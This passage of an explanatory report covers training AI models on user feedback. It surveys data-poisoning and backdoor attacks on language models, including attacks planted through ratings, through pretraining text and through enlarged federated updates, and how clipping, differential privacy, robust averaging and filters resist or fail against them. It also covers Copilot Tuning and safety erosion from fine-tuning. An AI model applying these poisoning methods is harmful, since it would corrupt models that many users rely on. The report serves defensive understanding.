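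This also suggests that the attack should be weakest on common topics. Many people ask about interest rates, for example, and some would mark down a false answer. The ordinary examples used by Hilel and colleagues included no such opposition because they were unrelated to the planted claims. Zephyr had also already trained on the collection they came from, so it had little left to learn from them. The experiments are therefore better evidence about obscure topics than about ones that honest users rate often.

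Clean data can help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a certain name. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written without the German instruction in reply to requests that didn't mention the name. The retrained copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question included the name. It probably learned from the extra lists to associate German with the name rather than with the number task. The effect vanished when the researchers used unrelated clean data instead. Even with 100,000 similar lists, the attack needed about 500 lists written under the German instruction.

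Other results show that the proportion of poisoned data still matters for some kinds of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that how much a model's overall quality declines depends on the proportion of corrupted text. Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's finding that poisoning less than about 5 per cent of preference data did not plant a backdoor that worked on every request. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which misleading a model by adding preference data may require many poisoned examples.

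There is good evidence that the count stays nearly constant for narrow effects planted through training text. For ratings, the evidence is mainly the multiple-choice results of Hilel and colleagues.

### What happens as the service grows

Suppose a narrow attack needs 250 ratings, and each user contributes two ratings to every training run. The table compares a small service with one that has a thousand times as many users.

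| | 10,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in one training run | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Share that 250 poisoned ratings make up | 1.25% | 0.00125% |
| Poisoned ratings needed if the share had to be 1.25% | 250 | 250,000 |
| People who receive the changed model | 10,000 | 10 million |

An attacker who submits 25 ratings a day needs ten days to reach 250. If the number of ratings matters, that is enough at either service, and the attack reaches a thousand times as many people at the larger one. If their share of all ratings mattered instead, the attacker would need 27 years at the larger service. A larger service also has more potential attackers. If one user in a million is willing to try, the small service probably has none and the large one has about ten.

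An attack's effect depends on how many poisoned ratings reach training. If the large service trained on a random sample of 20,000 ratings, it would use one in every thousand, and most likely none of the attacker's 250 would be included. To get 250 into the sample, the attacker would have to submit about 250,000. But sampling would also discard most of the evidence that makes pooling worthwhile.

### From a small model to a commercial service

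Commercial models are far larger than Zephyr, and Hilel and colleagues did not train one. They tried prompts on GPT-5, which can't show how the model would change after training on ratings. Research on poisoned pretraining text gives conflicting evidence about size:

- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful behaviour that survived clean later training and grew stronger with size. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, a model with 0.6 billion parameters showed the behaviour at least once on 13 per cent of prompts, and one with 4 billion on 93 per cent.
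- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent.

One team planted a specific action tied to a trigger and the other planted a general leaning, which may explain the difference in their results. Neither team tested ratings, and all of these models are small by commercial standards. There is no good basis for assuming that a larger model protects a service or makes the attack worse.

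Filtering is probably a bigger obstacle. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that providers may already have private filters that stop the attack, and say they contacted major providers about it. The requests in their experiments are unusual because each gives the model the content of the false answer, and many repeat the same claim. A provider could discard ratings on answers that merely repeat what the user wrote, or limit how many ratings on near-identical requests enter one training run. That would probably catch the published attack, though an attacker who knew the rules would try to disguise the requests.

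Filters that judge only the quality of the text are unlikely to be enough, since a false sentence can be as well written as a true one. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), standard filters for training text let through published sets of poisoned data at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean counterparts. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5 per cent of web pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with natural ones. Both teams tested filters for web text or other training documents. A feedback filter can also use other information, such as who gave the rating and what else that account has rated.

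As with GPT-4o's flattery, a user's approval doesn't mean an answer was good. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a user got round a model's safety rules and then praised the answers. That user may have had no interest in changing the model for anyone else, but training on the praise would have encouraged the same behaviour from the model.

A provider also cannot safely clear a suspicious batch of ratings by training a test model on that batch alone. In the German experiment, the poisoned lists appeared harmless by themselves. That experiment involved text rather than ratings, but a cautious provider would test the batch mixed with the ordinary data it will use.

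Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute makes an attack harder. If a service accepts at most five ratings per account in each training run, 250 ratings take 50 accounts. Someone can open 50 accounts fairly easily on a free consumer service, but not on one where an employer creates them. Google goes further with its keyboard and mathematically limits how much any one person can change the shared model. Even a strict limit per person has to withstand the combined effect of a group of attackers.

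*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also proposes changing the training itself. It describes a version of DPO that removes the preference pairs with the greatest potential impact on the model, and another that gives them less weight. Both are designed for an attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected answers, whereas the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* approves an answer that the model really gave. They might still help against the *LLM Hypnosis* attacker if that attacker's ratings have an unusually large influence. But a rare, correct lesson can have a large influence too. If only a handful of users had noticed that the refund tool rejects dashes, such a defence might throw out their ratings along with an attacker's.

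The direct evidence that ratings alone can plant false facts in a model still appears to come from one research group and two small models. The attack is a credible risk for a service that trains on unfiltered ratings, but that evidence doesn't show that it could corrupt ChatGPT or Cursor.

If the provider of Dana's assistant trained a separate adapter for each company, using only ratings from that company's staff, a fraudster with a consumer account could not affect any of the adapters. A dishonest employee could still mislead the assistant for everyone at the company, and might even find this easier than under shared training, because a company with 200 staff has many topics on which only one person ever rates answers.

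## Pooled learning that limits each person's influence: Google's keyboard

A provider can pool what it learns from many people and still limit how far any one of them can change the result. Google does this with Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. Gboard's small language models suggest the next word, complete phrases and choose between possible readings of a mistyped word. Real typing is valuable training data because it differs from the text on web pages, but it also includes door codes, diagnoses and addresses. A model that serves a whole country could reveal these to strangers, or repeat something an attacker planted.

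### Training without collecting the text

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays spread across many devices. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Gboard used it. One round of training ran like this:

1. Google's server sent the current model to several thousand phones that used the same language in the same country. A phone qualified only while it was charging and on an unmetered network.
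2. Each phone trained its copy of the model on its owner's typing.
3. The phone subtracted the weights it had received from the weights it now had. The difference, called an update, is a long list of numbers.
4. The phone sent its update to the server, which averaged all the updates.
5. The server used the average to change the shared model and began the next round, usually with other phones.

After several hundred or several thousand rounds, Google tested the model and installed it on phones.

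Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, emphasise that the typed text stayed on each phone. This helps because there is no central archive of messages to steal, but an update can still reveal what a person typed. In the word-prediction model that researchers attacked in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), 94 per cent of the weights belonged to individual words. Of these, a participant's training changed only the weights for words in that participant's text, so anyone who saw the update could work out which words the participant had used.

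Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, gives the server the sum of the updates and hides the individual ones. Google used it for US English and Spanish in Spain, although it slowed training. The protocol doesn't stop the finished model from memorising a phrase, and it makes poisoning harder to spot because the server can't inspect individual updates.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues proposed testing for memorisation by planting a made-up secret in the training data. Suppose the secret is a sentence ending in a random four-digit PIN. After training, the tester ranks all 10,000 possible PINs from most to least probable according to the model. The model's "exposure" is log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true PIN), which is about 13.3 if the true PIN ranks first and about 1 if it ranks in the middle. In another test, membership inference, an attacker tries to tell from the model's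 behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data.

Google used planted secrets to audit a 2020 version of its keyboard model. Passing such a test shows only that one kind of attack failed, so Google then sought a mathematical guarantee.

### A guarantee for each person

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Let D be the data of everyone who takes part, and let D′ be the same data with everything from one person removed. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

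Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, no outcome becomes much more or less likely because one person took part. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. The other term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for outcomes that break the main limit, and Google sets it to one in ten billion.

This is user-level privacy because D′ leaves out everything one person typed. A guarantee that covered only single messages would give much weaker protection to someone who had sent thousands. Strictly, Google's guarantee applies to each device, so it is weaker for a person who contributes from both a phone and a tablet.

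Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, treat an ε of 1 as strong and an ε of 10 as reasonable. At 1, including a person's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. At 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is a weak guarantee. These limits are worst cases, and Xu and Zhang cite audits suggesting that real models may leak less than the formula allows.

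*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that privacy loss also adds up when a provider analyses the same data repeatedly. Google's published figures cover a single training run, so they don't give the total privacy loss for someone whose phone helps train several versions.

### Clipping and noise

To obtain the guarantee, Google first limits the length of each update. The length ‖Δ‖ of an update Δ is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Clipping replaces Δ with

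Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

An update longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.

Suppose 10,000 users take part in a round and C = 1. Compared with sending nothing, one user can change the sum of the updates by at most 1, and therefore the average by at most 1/10,000. If 100 users collude, they can move the average by at most 1/100. Without clipping, a single attacker could send an update of length 10,000 and move the average by 1, which is as far as all 10,000 users together could move it with clipping.

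Clipping alone isn't enough for privacy, because someone who could compare the exact averages with and without one person's data would still see a difference. The server therefore adds random noise to the sum, with a scale equal to C times a number called the noise multiplier. For British English, Xu and colleagues used a C of 5, a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 phones per round. The noise in each weight therefore has a scale of 35, seven times the maximum length of one phone's whole update.

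The model can still learn because common patterns push it the same way in thousands of updates, while the noise has no consistent direction. Google's algorithm also adds the noise to the running total of all rounds, so the noise builds up more slowly than it would if the algorithm added fresh noise to each round separately.

With more participants in each round, the system can add more noise to protect privacy with little or no loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Although both numbers rose about 13-fold, accuracy was similar or slightly better in tests on more than three languages. Pooling helped Cursor find small improvements among noisy reactions, and here it also helps hide each person's contribution.

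### Google's figures, and what privacy cost

Google often reports privacy as ρ (rho), a related measure. Smaller values again mean stronger privacy. A ρ of 0.25 corresponds to an ε of about 4.5, and a ρ of 1.86 to about 13.7. The table gives some of the results Xu and colleagues reported from live tests in 2023, all with at least 6,500 phones per round.

| Language and country | Estimated phones | Most rounds one phone joined | ρ | Change in accuracy | Previous model |
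|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 8 | 1.86 | +7.8% | Older statistical model |
| German, Germany | 3.24 million | 4 | 0.48 | +12.5% | Older statistical model |
| English, US | 13 million | 7 | 1.31 | +0.1% | Neural network without differential privacy |
| English, India | 7.72 million | 6 | 1.14 | +0.4% | Neural network without differential privacy |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3 | 0.45 | +0.3% | Neural network without differential privacy |

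The last three rows are the best evidence of how much limiting each person's influence hurts performance, and they show almost no loss. People in the US chose the new model's suggestions 0.39 per cent less often. The private models were also pre-trained on public web text, which may have hidden some of the loss.

Small populations get weaker privacy guarantees because the same phones have to take part again sooner. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, Google runs out of new ones after about 153 rounds. Portugal had the fewest phones in the table and the weakest guarantee.

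By February 2024, according to Xu and Zhang, Google had launched more than 30 of these models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. It achieved the lowest ε in Brazil by using more than 12,000 phones per round and letting each phone join at most two of 2,000 rounds. In Spain, where fewer people use the keyboard, a better algorithm reduced ε from 5.37 to 3.42.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. Google had replaced the remaining models that used federated learning alone. It had also started pre-training models on phone conversations invented by a large language model, which made next-word accuracy 22.8 per cent higher, in relative terms, than pre-training on web text. Most of that advantage disappeared after private training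 on real typing, and Google still considered this training essential.

The bigger change is that text now leaves the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt the training text and upload it to Google. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to process the data. Only those programs can obtain the decryption keys, and they run inside secure hardware meant to keep even the server's operator from reading the text. The keys also expire, for example after 30 days.

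Outsiders can now inspect the code that adds the noise, whereas in the old system they had to trust Google's server to add it. But in this form of federated learning, what users type can leave their phones, and they have to trust the secure hardware with it. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

Collecting the uploads first lets Google spread each phone's contributions evenly over the training run. For one English model, this reduced ρ from 0.641 to 0.215 and training time from two months to three weeks. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and how often people corrected suggestions were about the same as before. A Japanese model trained the old way used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, while the new system used data from 17.8 million.

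### Why the same limit hinders poisoning

The limit also applies to an attacker's update. If outsiders can barely tell whether a person took part, that person can't have changed the model much, whether their typing was honest or malicious. But the protection weakens quickly against groups, because the factor in the formula grows from e^ε to about e^(kε) for k people acting together. At an ε of 1, one person can make a bad outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, while ten people can make it at most about 22,000 times as likely.

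Fake accounts are an obvious way around the limit, because clipping applies to each device separately, even if one person controls many of them. Small effects can also add up over rounds. In the example with 10,000 users, 100 colluders who took part in 500 rounds could move the model by up to 5, if the server applied each average in full. If each phone could join only two rounds, the attacker would need 25,000 phones to move the model that far.

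In Gboard's older design, however, each phone clipped its own update and kept the timer that limited how often it took part. Xu and colleagues state that a phone that broke the rules could not weaken the privacy of those that followed them. It might still have been able to poison the model. Secure aggregation kept the server from seeing an oversized update, so the limit on poisoning depended on phones following the rules or on some further check. The 2026 design should be safer in this respect because the server's program does the training and the clipping. A phone that breaks the rules can still upload false text, but it can't submit an update designed to overwrite the model.

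*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* shows how powerful such an update can be. The researchers simulated federated learning with 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of them in each round. The attacker wanted the shared model to suggest a chosen word after a chosen sentence, and enlarged the malicious update so that averaging would not cancel it out. An attacker who controlled 0.01 per cent of the participants, about eight, could make the model suggest that word half the time on average. An attacker who supplied only poisoned text needed 2.5 per cent, about 2,100 participants, to do the same.

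The researchers then added clipping and noise to rounds of 1,000 participants. The attack still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled at least 50 participants, or 5 per cent of a round. Stricter clipping and more noise could stop it, but also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

Five per cent of a Gboard round would be 325 phones. If every phone were equally likely to be chosen, an attacker would need to control about 210,000 of the estimated 4.2 million in Spain to average that many per round. This is only a rough guide, because Google's model and noise settings were different. The older system also favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, so an attacker who kept many phones permanently on charge would have needed fewer.

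Rare triggers are harder to remove. Honest participants' updates soon overwrote the attacker's work when the planted sentence was common, but they rarely changed the weights relevant to an unusual sentence, so the false suggestion lasted longer. The number of poisoned ratings can matter more than their share, probably because few honest ratings counteract them either.

### Averages that discount outliers

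A server can use robust averaging, which gives unusual updates less influence, instead of shrinking every update to a common limit. For each weight in the model, it might take the median of the participants' numbers, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest numbers before averaging. Another rule, Krum, picks the update closest to its neighbours.

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested these rules on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The attacker controlled 10 of the 100 participants and tried to make the model misclassify images that contained a trigger. The table shows the percentage of these images on which the attack succeeded.

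| Rule | One large attack in a single round | Small attacks over many rounds | Small attacks with rare images as the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4 | 58.2 | 46.6 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 50.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 32.5 |

Clipping stopped the single large attack completely but did little against patient attackers and nothing against rare triggers. The median and the trimmed mean failed against repeated attacks because each malicious update looked much like an honest one. Krum did best against them, but several enlarged updates that resembled one another could defeat it in a single round. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose the attack it handles worst. Ten per cent of participants is a very large share for Gboard, so the success rates are weak evidence of Google's own risk.

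These rules also discard honest people's contributions. With no attacker present, using the median reduced accuracy on Dao and colleagues' image task from 74.8 to 54.1 per cent, while clipping reduced it only to 73.3 per cent. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, using the median lowered next-word accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent. Most of these rules also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

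### How far this reaches large language models

Google's new system has so far trained models with up to 10 million parameters. The models behind chat assistants are at least hundreds of times larger. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma*, the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy had 1 billion parameters. Noise made its training less stable and required much larger batches of examples and more computing.

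Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than training one from scratch, but differential privacy still reduces its quality. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) reports that differential privacy lowered both exposure and the success of membership inference, but also made the models less useful, by an amount that varied widely with the fine-tuning method. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes the loss of quality as often substantial.

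*DP-SelFT* protects individual training examples, which is a weaker guarantee than Gboard's. If Dana had written 200 messages, an ε of 1 for each message would allow a factor of up to e^200 for all of them together, which is no protection. The evidence for private fine-tuning of large models therefore does not yet show that a chat service could give each user the protection Gboard offers.

Federated training of large models has a similar difficulty with noise. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the largest noise multiplier that kept training stable was 0.0001, and even that clearly reduced quality. The number isn't directly comparable with Gboard's 7, because each participant added noise to their own update. But the researchers did not consider so little noise a practical privacy defence.

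Robust averaging has not solved the poisoning problem for these models either. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 across simulated participants. On a test of whether the model avoids harmful answers, it scored 90.8 with no attackers and 51.7 when 30 per cent of participants trained on harmful material. The trimmed mean gave 51.5, and a version of Krum that averages several updates gave 60.2. A detector trained on labelled examples of malicious updates raised the score to between 84 and 92, though it might do worse against an attack unlike those examples.

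People can also harm the model unintentionally if they don't realise that their data contains toxic text. *FedDetox* (2026) proposes cleaning this data on the device before training. Clipping offers limited help if many people have the same kind of bad data, because their updates all push the model in the same direction.

Google applies private learning to larger models without training them on users' text. It trains a small model privately on real typing and uses it to find which invented conversations most resemble what people write. Google then gives those conversations more weight when it fine-tunes the large model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. The large model learns how people generally write, but probably little about any one person's habits.

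### Unusual users and the mixed design

Limits on individual influence also make it harder for a model to learn from people with unusual needs. Suppose 30 of 10,000 users in a round write in a regional dialect. With C = 1, they can move the average by at most 0.003, and the noise may hide even that. The training procedure can't distinguish a rare medical term from a family's door code or an attacker's planted phrase, because all three come from a few people. A guarantee that hides the door code will therefore tend to suppress the medical term too.

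Gboard's models also work from fixed lists of about 10,000 to 30,000 words. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a separate private method that finds words missing from the lists. This helps with new slang that many people use, but it can't do much for a word that only one household uses, since revealing that word would violate the privacy the method is meant to protect.

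Personalised federated learning deals with this by dividing the model into a shared core and a private part for each user. If w stands for the shared weights and vᵢ for user i's private weights, training minimises the total error across all users, Σ Lᵢ(w, vᵢ). Each phone adjusts both parts on its own data but sends the server only its update to w. When the user types, the phone combines the latest shared core with the private part it has kept.

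In the support assistant, the shared core could learn from all three companies that the payment tool rejects dashes. A private part for the retailer could learn the £200 refund limit without the hotel group receiving it. A private part works the same way for one person as for a tenant. Daly and colleagues mention that Apple has used federated learning in a system for personalised speech recognition in Siri, its voice assistant.

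The private part of the model needs no added noise as long as it stays with its owner's data, so it can learn a rare word exactly. But it learns from only one user's data, so it may also learn that user's mistakes. The shared core still needs clipping and noise, because its updates come from private text and everyone receives the result.

It is less clear how well the combination resists attack. Tao and colleagues note that most work on federated training of large language models, including personalised versions, has focused on performance and efficiency, and that few studies have systematically examined malicious participants.

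## A separately tuned model for each organisation: Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning

Personalised federated learning gives each person a private part of a shared model. A provider can do the same for a whole organisation, which usually has far more data than one person, as well as its own rules and house style. Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning works at the organisation level, letting a company train a language model on its own documents and use it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work.

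### A paused service

Microsoft (2025) announced Copilot Tuning in May 2025 as a way for companies to tune models without a team of data scientists. It was still a preview when Microsoft paused it in August 2026. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an undated copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, Microsoft would discard any training run that had not finished by 20 August, but agents that already used a tuned model would keep working.

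Microsoft is rebuilding the service inside Copilot Studio, its tool for creating agents. It planned a preview from September 2026 and a worldwide release beginning in December. The new version will have a "skill-based architecture". Skills are usually written instructions, so more of what a company teaches Copilot may become readable. But Microsoft's notice also mentions possible ways to reuse models companies have already trained, so tuned weights may remain part of the service.

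Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a more ambitious service, announced in June. The service applies reinforcement learning to a customer's own workflows and produces tuned models, along with skills and the software that runs them. At the time, customers could get it only in a private preview with help from Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft also plans to offer it in Copilot Studio. The company did not call the service a replacement for Copilot Tuning.

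### What a company supplied, and where training ran

Copilot Tuning learned from files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. According to an early Microsoft guide, an employee at the customer company chose the files and named the security groups (lists of staff used to control access) that could use the model. The software left out any file those groups could not open and turned the rest into training examples. Experts at the company then judged the examples in up to five batches. After a training run of up to 24 hours, the employee compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's and decided whether to publish the tuned model.

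Later versions offered three kinds of tuning, according to Microsoft's overview. A company could give an agent clearer goals and examples, connect it to more tools, or train its model. Only training changed the model's weights. Training could also use employees' reactions. In Microsoft's example, an answer about holiday policy gets positive feedback, and training then makes that answer more likely in similar situations. The same kind of feedback contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, though here it is used within one company.

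According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the service copied the chosen files into a storage area isolated to that tenant. It kept the copy while the tuned agent was active, for up to two years. Microsoft states that tuned models are private and that a customer's data does not train general models for other tenants. Ratings are a partial exception. In an older overview, Microsoft says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Copilot goes to its product team, which uses it to find common problems and improve the model.

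Only organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences qualified. By default, every licensed user in these organisations could tune an agent, although administrators could restrict tuning to particular people or turn it off. Microsoft's guide is inconsistent about what happens to existing tuned agents when tuning is turned off. According to one passage, they stop working, but according to a table and a later passage, people can keep using them. Blocking or deleting a faulty agent directly is therefore a more reliable way to stop it than turning off tuning.

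### How small an adapter is

Microsoft says in its guides that tuning adjusts the model's weights, but not whether the service saves a complete new model or only an adapter. Adapters are the usual choice when many customers each need their own version, because they are much smaller than complete models. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the best-known kind, low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA* (2021).

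Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent of the number in W. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the shared one.

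The rank limits what the adapter can learn. BA has the same dimensions as W, but every change it makes has to pass through 16 numbers. Hu and colleagues reasoned that adapting a model to one task requires changing it in only a few directions. On GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, using a rank of 4 on some of the matrices reduced the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, instead of 35 terabytes.

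### One server, many adapters

A server does not have to build W′ for each tenant. For an input x, it can use the fact that

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

The first term is the same calculation for every tenant, so the server does it for a whole batch of requests at once, even if the batch includes requests from both the retailer and the hotel group. It then calculates the second term, which takes less computation, separately with each tenant's own B and A.

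*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) showed that this works with thousands of adapters. The system keeps all of them in the server's ordinary memory and copies an adapter to the graphics processor only when a request needs it. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one processor, it handled about 8 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.6 with 2,000. Serving one more tenant therefore takes little extra computing capacity, provided that tenants don't all send requests at the same moment.

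Because the tenants share W, a fault in the provider's base model is likely to affect all of them. An adapter also fits only the base model it was trained with, because BA is a correction to one particular W. When the provider releases a better base model, it has to retrain and retest every tenant's adapter or keep the old model running.

### When a tenant's own data is enough

A company that learns only from itself avoids other companies' habits, but it has less evidence. Statisticians deal with this trade-off by *shrinkage*, which means pulling an estimate based on little data towards the average of a larger group. Suppose the provider wants to know how formal the retailer's replies to customers should be. The best simple estimate combines the retailer's own average with the average across all tenants, and the weight on the retailer's own data is

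w = t / (t + s/n)

The variance between tenants, t, measures how much the right level of formality differs from one company to another. The noise variance, s, measures how much individual examples scatter within one company, and n is the number of examples from the retailer. The table shows average squared errors for t = 1 and s = 25, assuming there are enough tenants for the provider to know the overall average accurately.

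| Examples from the tenant | Weight on its own data | Error with own data only | Error with the overall average only | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

With five examples, the retailer would do much better using the other tenants' average than its own data. The two would do equally well at 25 examples, where s/n equals t. With 500, the other tenants' data would add almost nothing.

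The formula also shows why the two halves of Dana's correction belong in different places. The payment tool rejects dashes at every company, so t is zero and the retailer's data should get no special weight. The £200 limit differs between companies, and a manager can state it exactly, so s is close to zero and one example is enough. That example should go in a written rule, because training a model on a single example is unreliable. Separate training makes most sense between these extremes, for habits that differ between companies, are hard to write down and show up in hundreds of documents.

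Tuning an adapter has a roughly similar effect to calculating w for each of a model's billions of weights, which nobody does. This is because the model starts from what it learned from everyone and moves further from that as the tenant supplies more evidence.

Research on personal adapters fits this pattern. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Personalization of Large Language Models* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tested a separate adapter for each user against a search of that user's past writing. Compared with a model that had no personal information, adapters improved results by an average of 1.07 per cent, search by 14.92 per cent, and both together by 15.98 per cent. Adapters worked better for users with more data, but one person's history was usually too short to justify training one.

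A large organisation is in a better position, which may partly explain Microsoft's 5,000-licence minimum, although the company's guide doesn't give a reason for it. The same reasoning applies to the organisation-specific versions of Composer that Cursor has said it is exploring. A software company with thousands of developers could use its existing code to teach a model its internal libraries and conventions, but would struggle to do so using only its developers' noisy reactions.

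### Gains, and what tuning can damage

Microsoft reports in its announcement of Frontier Tuning that its own human resources department raised successful task completion from 13 to 87 per cent. The gain is large but hard to interpret, because Microsoft doesn't give the number of tasks or say how it judged success. Frontier Tuning also changes an agent's skills and the software around it, so better instructions could account for much of the gain.

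Microsoft's own tests also suggest that tuning can lower costs. The Decoder's *Build 2026* reports that a Microsoft model tuned for the spreadsheet program Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in an internal test while running up to ten times more efficiently. A model tuned for the consultancy McKinsey won more comparisons than any other system tested, at about a tenth of the cost. These results make it plausible that a small specialised model can replace a large general one for a repetitive job. However, Microsoft tested the models on tasks it had tuned them for, and didn't measure whether they became worse at others.

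Adapters do less of this kind of damage than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics. The adapted models generally learned less of the new subject than fully fine-tuned ones, but kept more of their ability at other tasks. But in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Most companies' collections of refund letters or contracts are probably small enough for an adapter.

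Safety training is easier to damage. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. The share of dangerous requests in a test set that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and for a small Llama 2 model it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. Both models are old, and providers have since had time to add checks, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to Copilot. But the experiment showed that a customer could weaken a model's refusals by accident.

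An adapter's small size does not prevent this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad advice on a narrow subject, such as medicine, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause this. For the matrix in the example above, such an adapter would have only 8,192 weights.

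A provider can test one shared model thoroughly for safety once for everybody, but it would have to test 2,000 tuned models separately, and test each one again whenever it is retrained. Customers' own evaluations can't replace these tests. In Copilot Tuning, companies scored a tuned model against their own goals, and a company using a scoring guide for refund letters would not find out that its model had become more willing to help someone write a threat.

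### Document permissions after training

When an assistant searches a company's files, the software can check for each question whether the person asking may open each document. It can't do this for facts the model learned during tuning, because the model doesn't store each document separately and everyone who uses it shares the same weights.

Copilot Tuning dealt with this by matching the audience to the training data. It trained only on files that the chosen security groups could open, and only members of those groups could use the model to build agents. This rule is sensible at the time of training, because the model cannot expose files that all its users can already read. Microsoft goes further and says that tuned agents return only information the user is authorised to see. That is credible for documents the agent looks up live, but for anything stored in the weights, it holds only while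 everyone who can use the model can still open the files it was trained on.

The match can fail later. Microsoft explains that the training copy records who had access at the time of tuning and is not updated when the original files change. The agent's owner can also change who may use it at any time. Suppose the retailer tunes a planning assistant on files that its store managers can read, including a list of shops due to close. The owner later opens the assistant to the support desk. Dana, who was never allowed to see the list, asks how many staff the Leeds shop will need in the spring, and the assistant answers that the shop will have closed by then.

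Microsoft's documentation is fairly open about several of these limits:

- If someone loses access to a file, the model doesn't change. An administrator has to update the permissions on the model by hand, according to Microsoft's older overview.
- Rules that prevent staff from sharing sensitive data, or that require the company to delete files after a set time, don't carry over from the originals to the training copy.
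- If a person whose data the company used makes a valid deletion request, the company must retrain the model. Deleting the agent removes the model and the training copy, but also everything useful it had learned.

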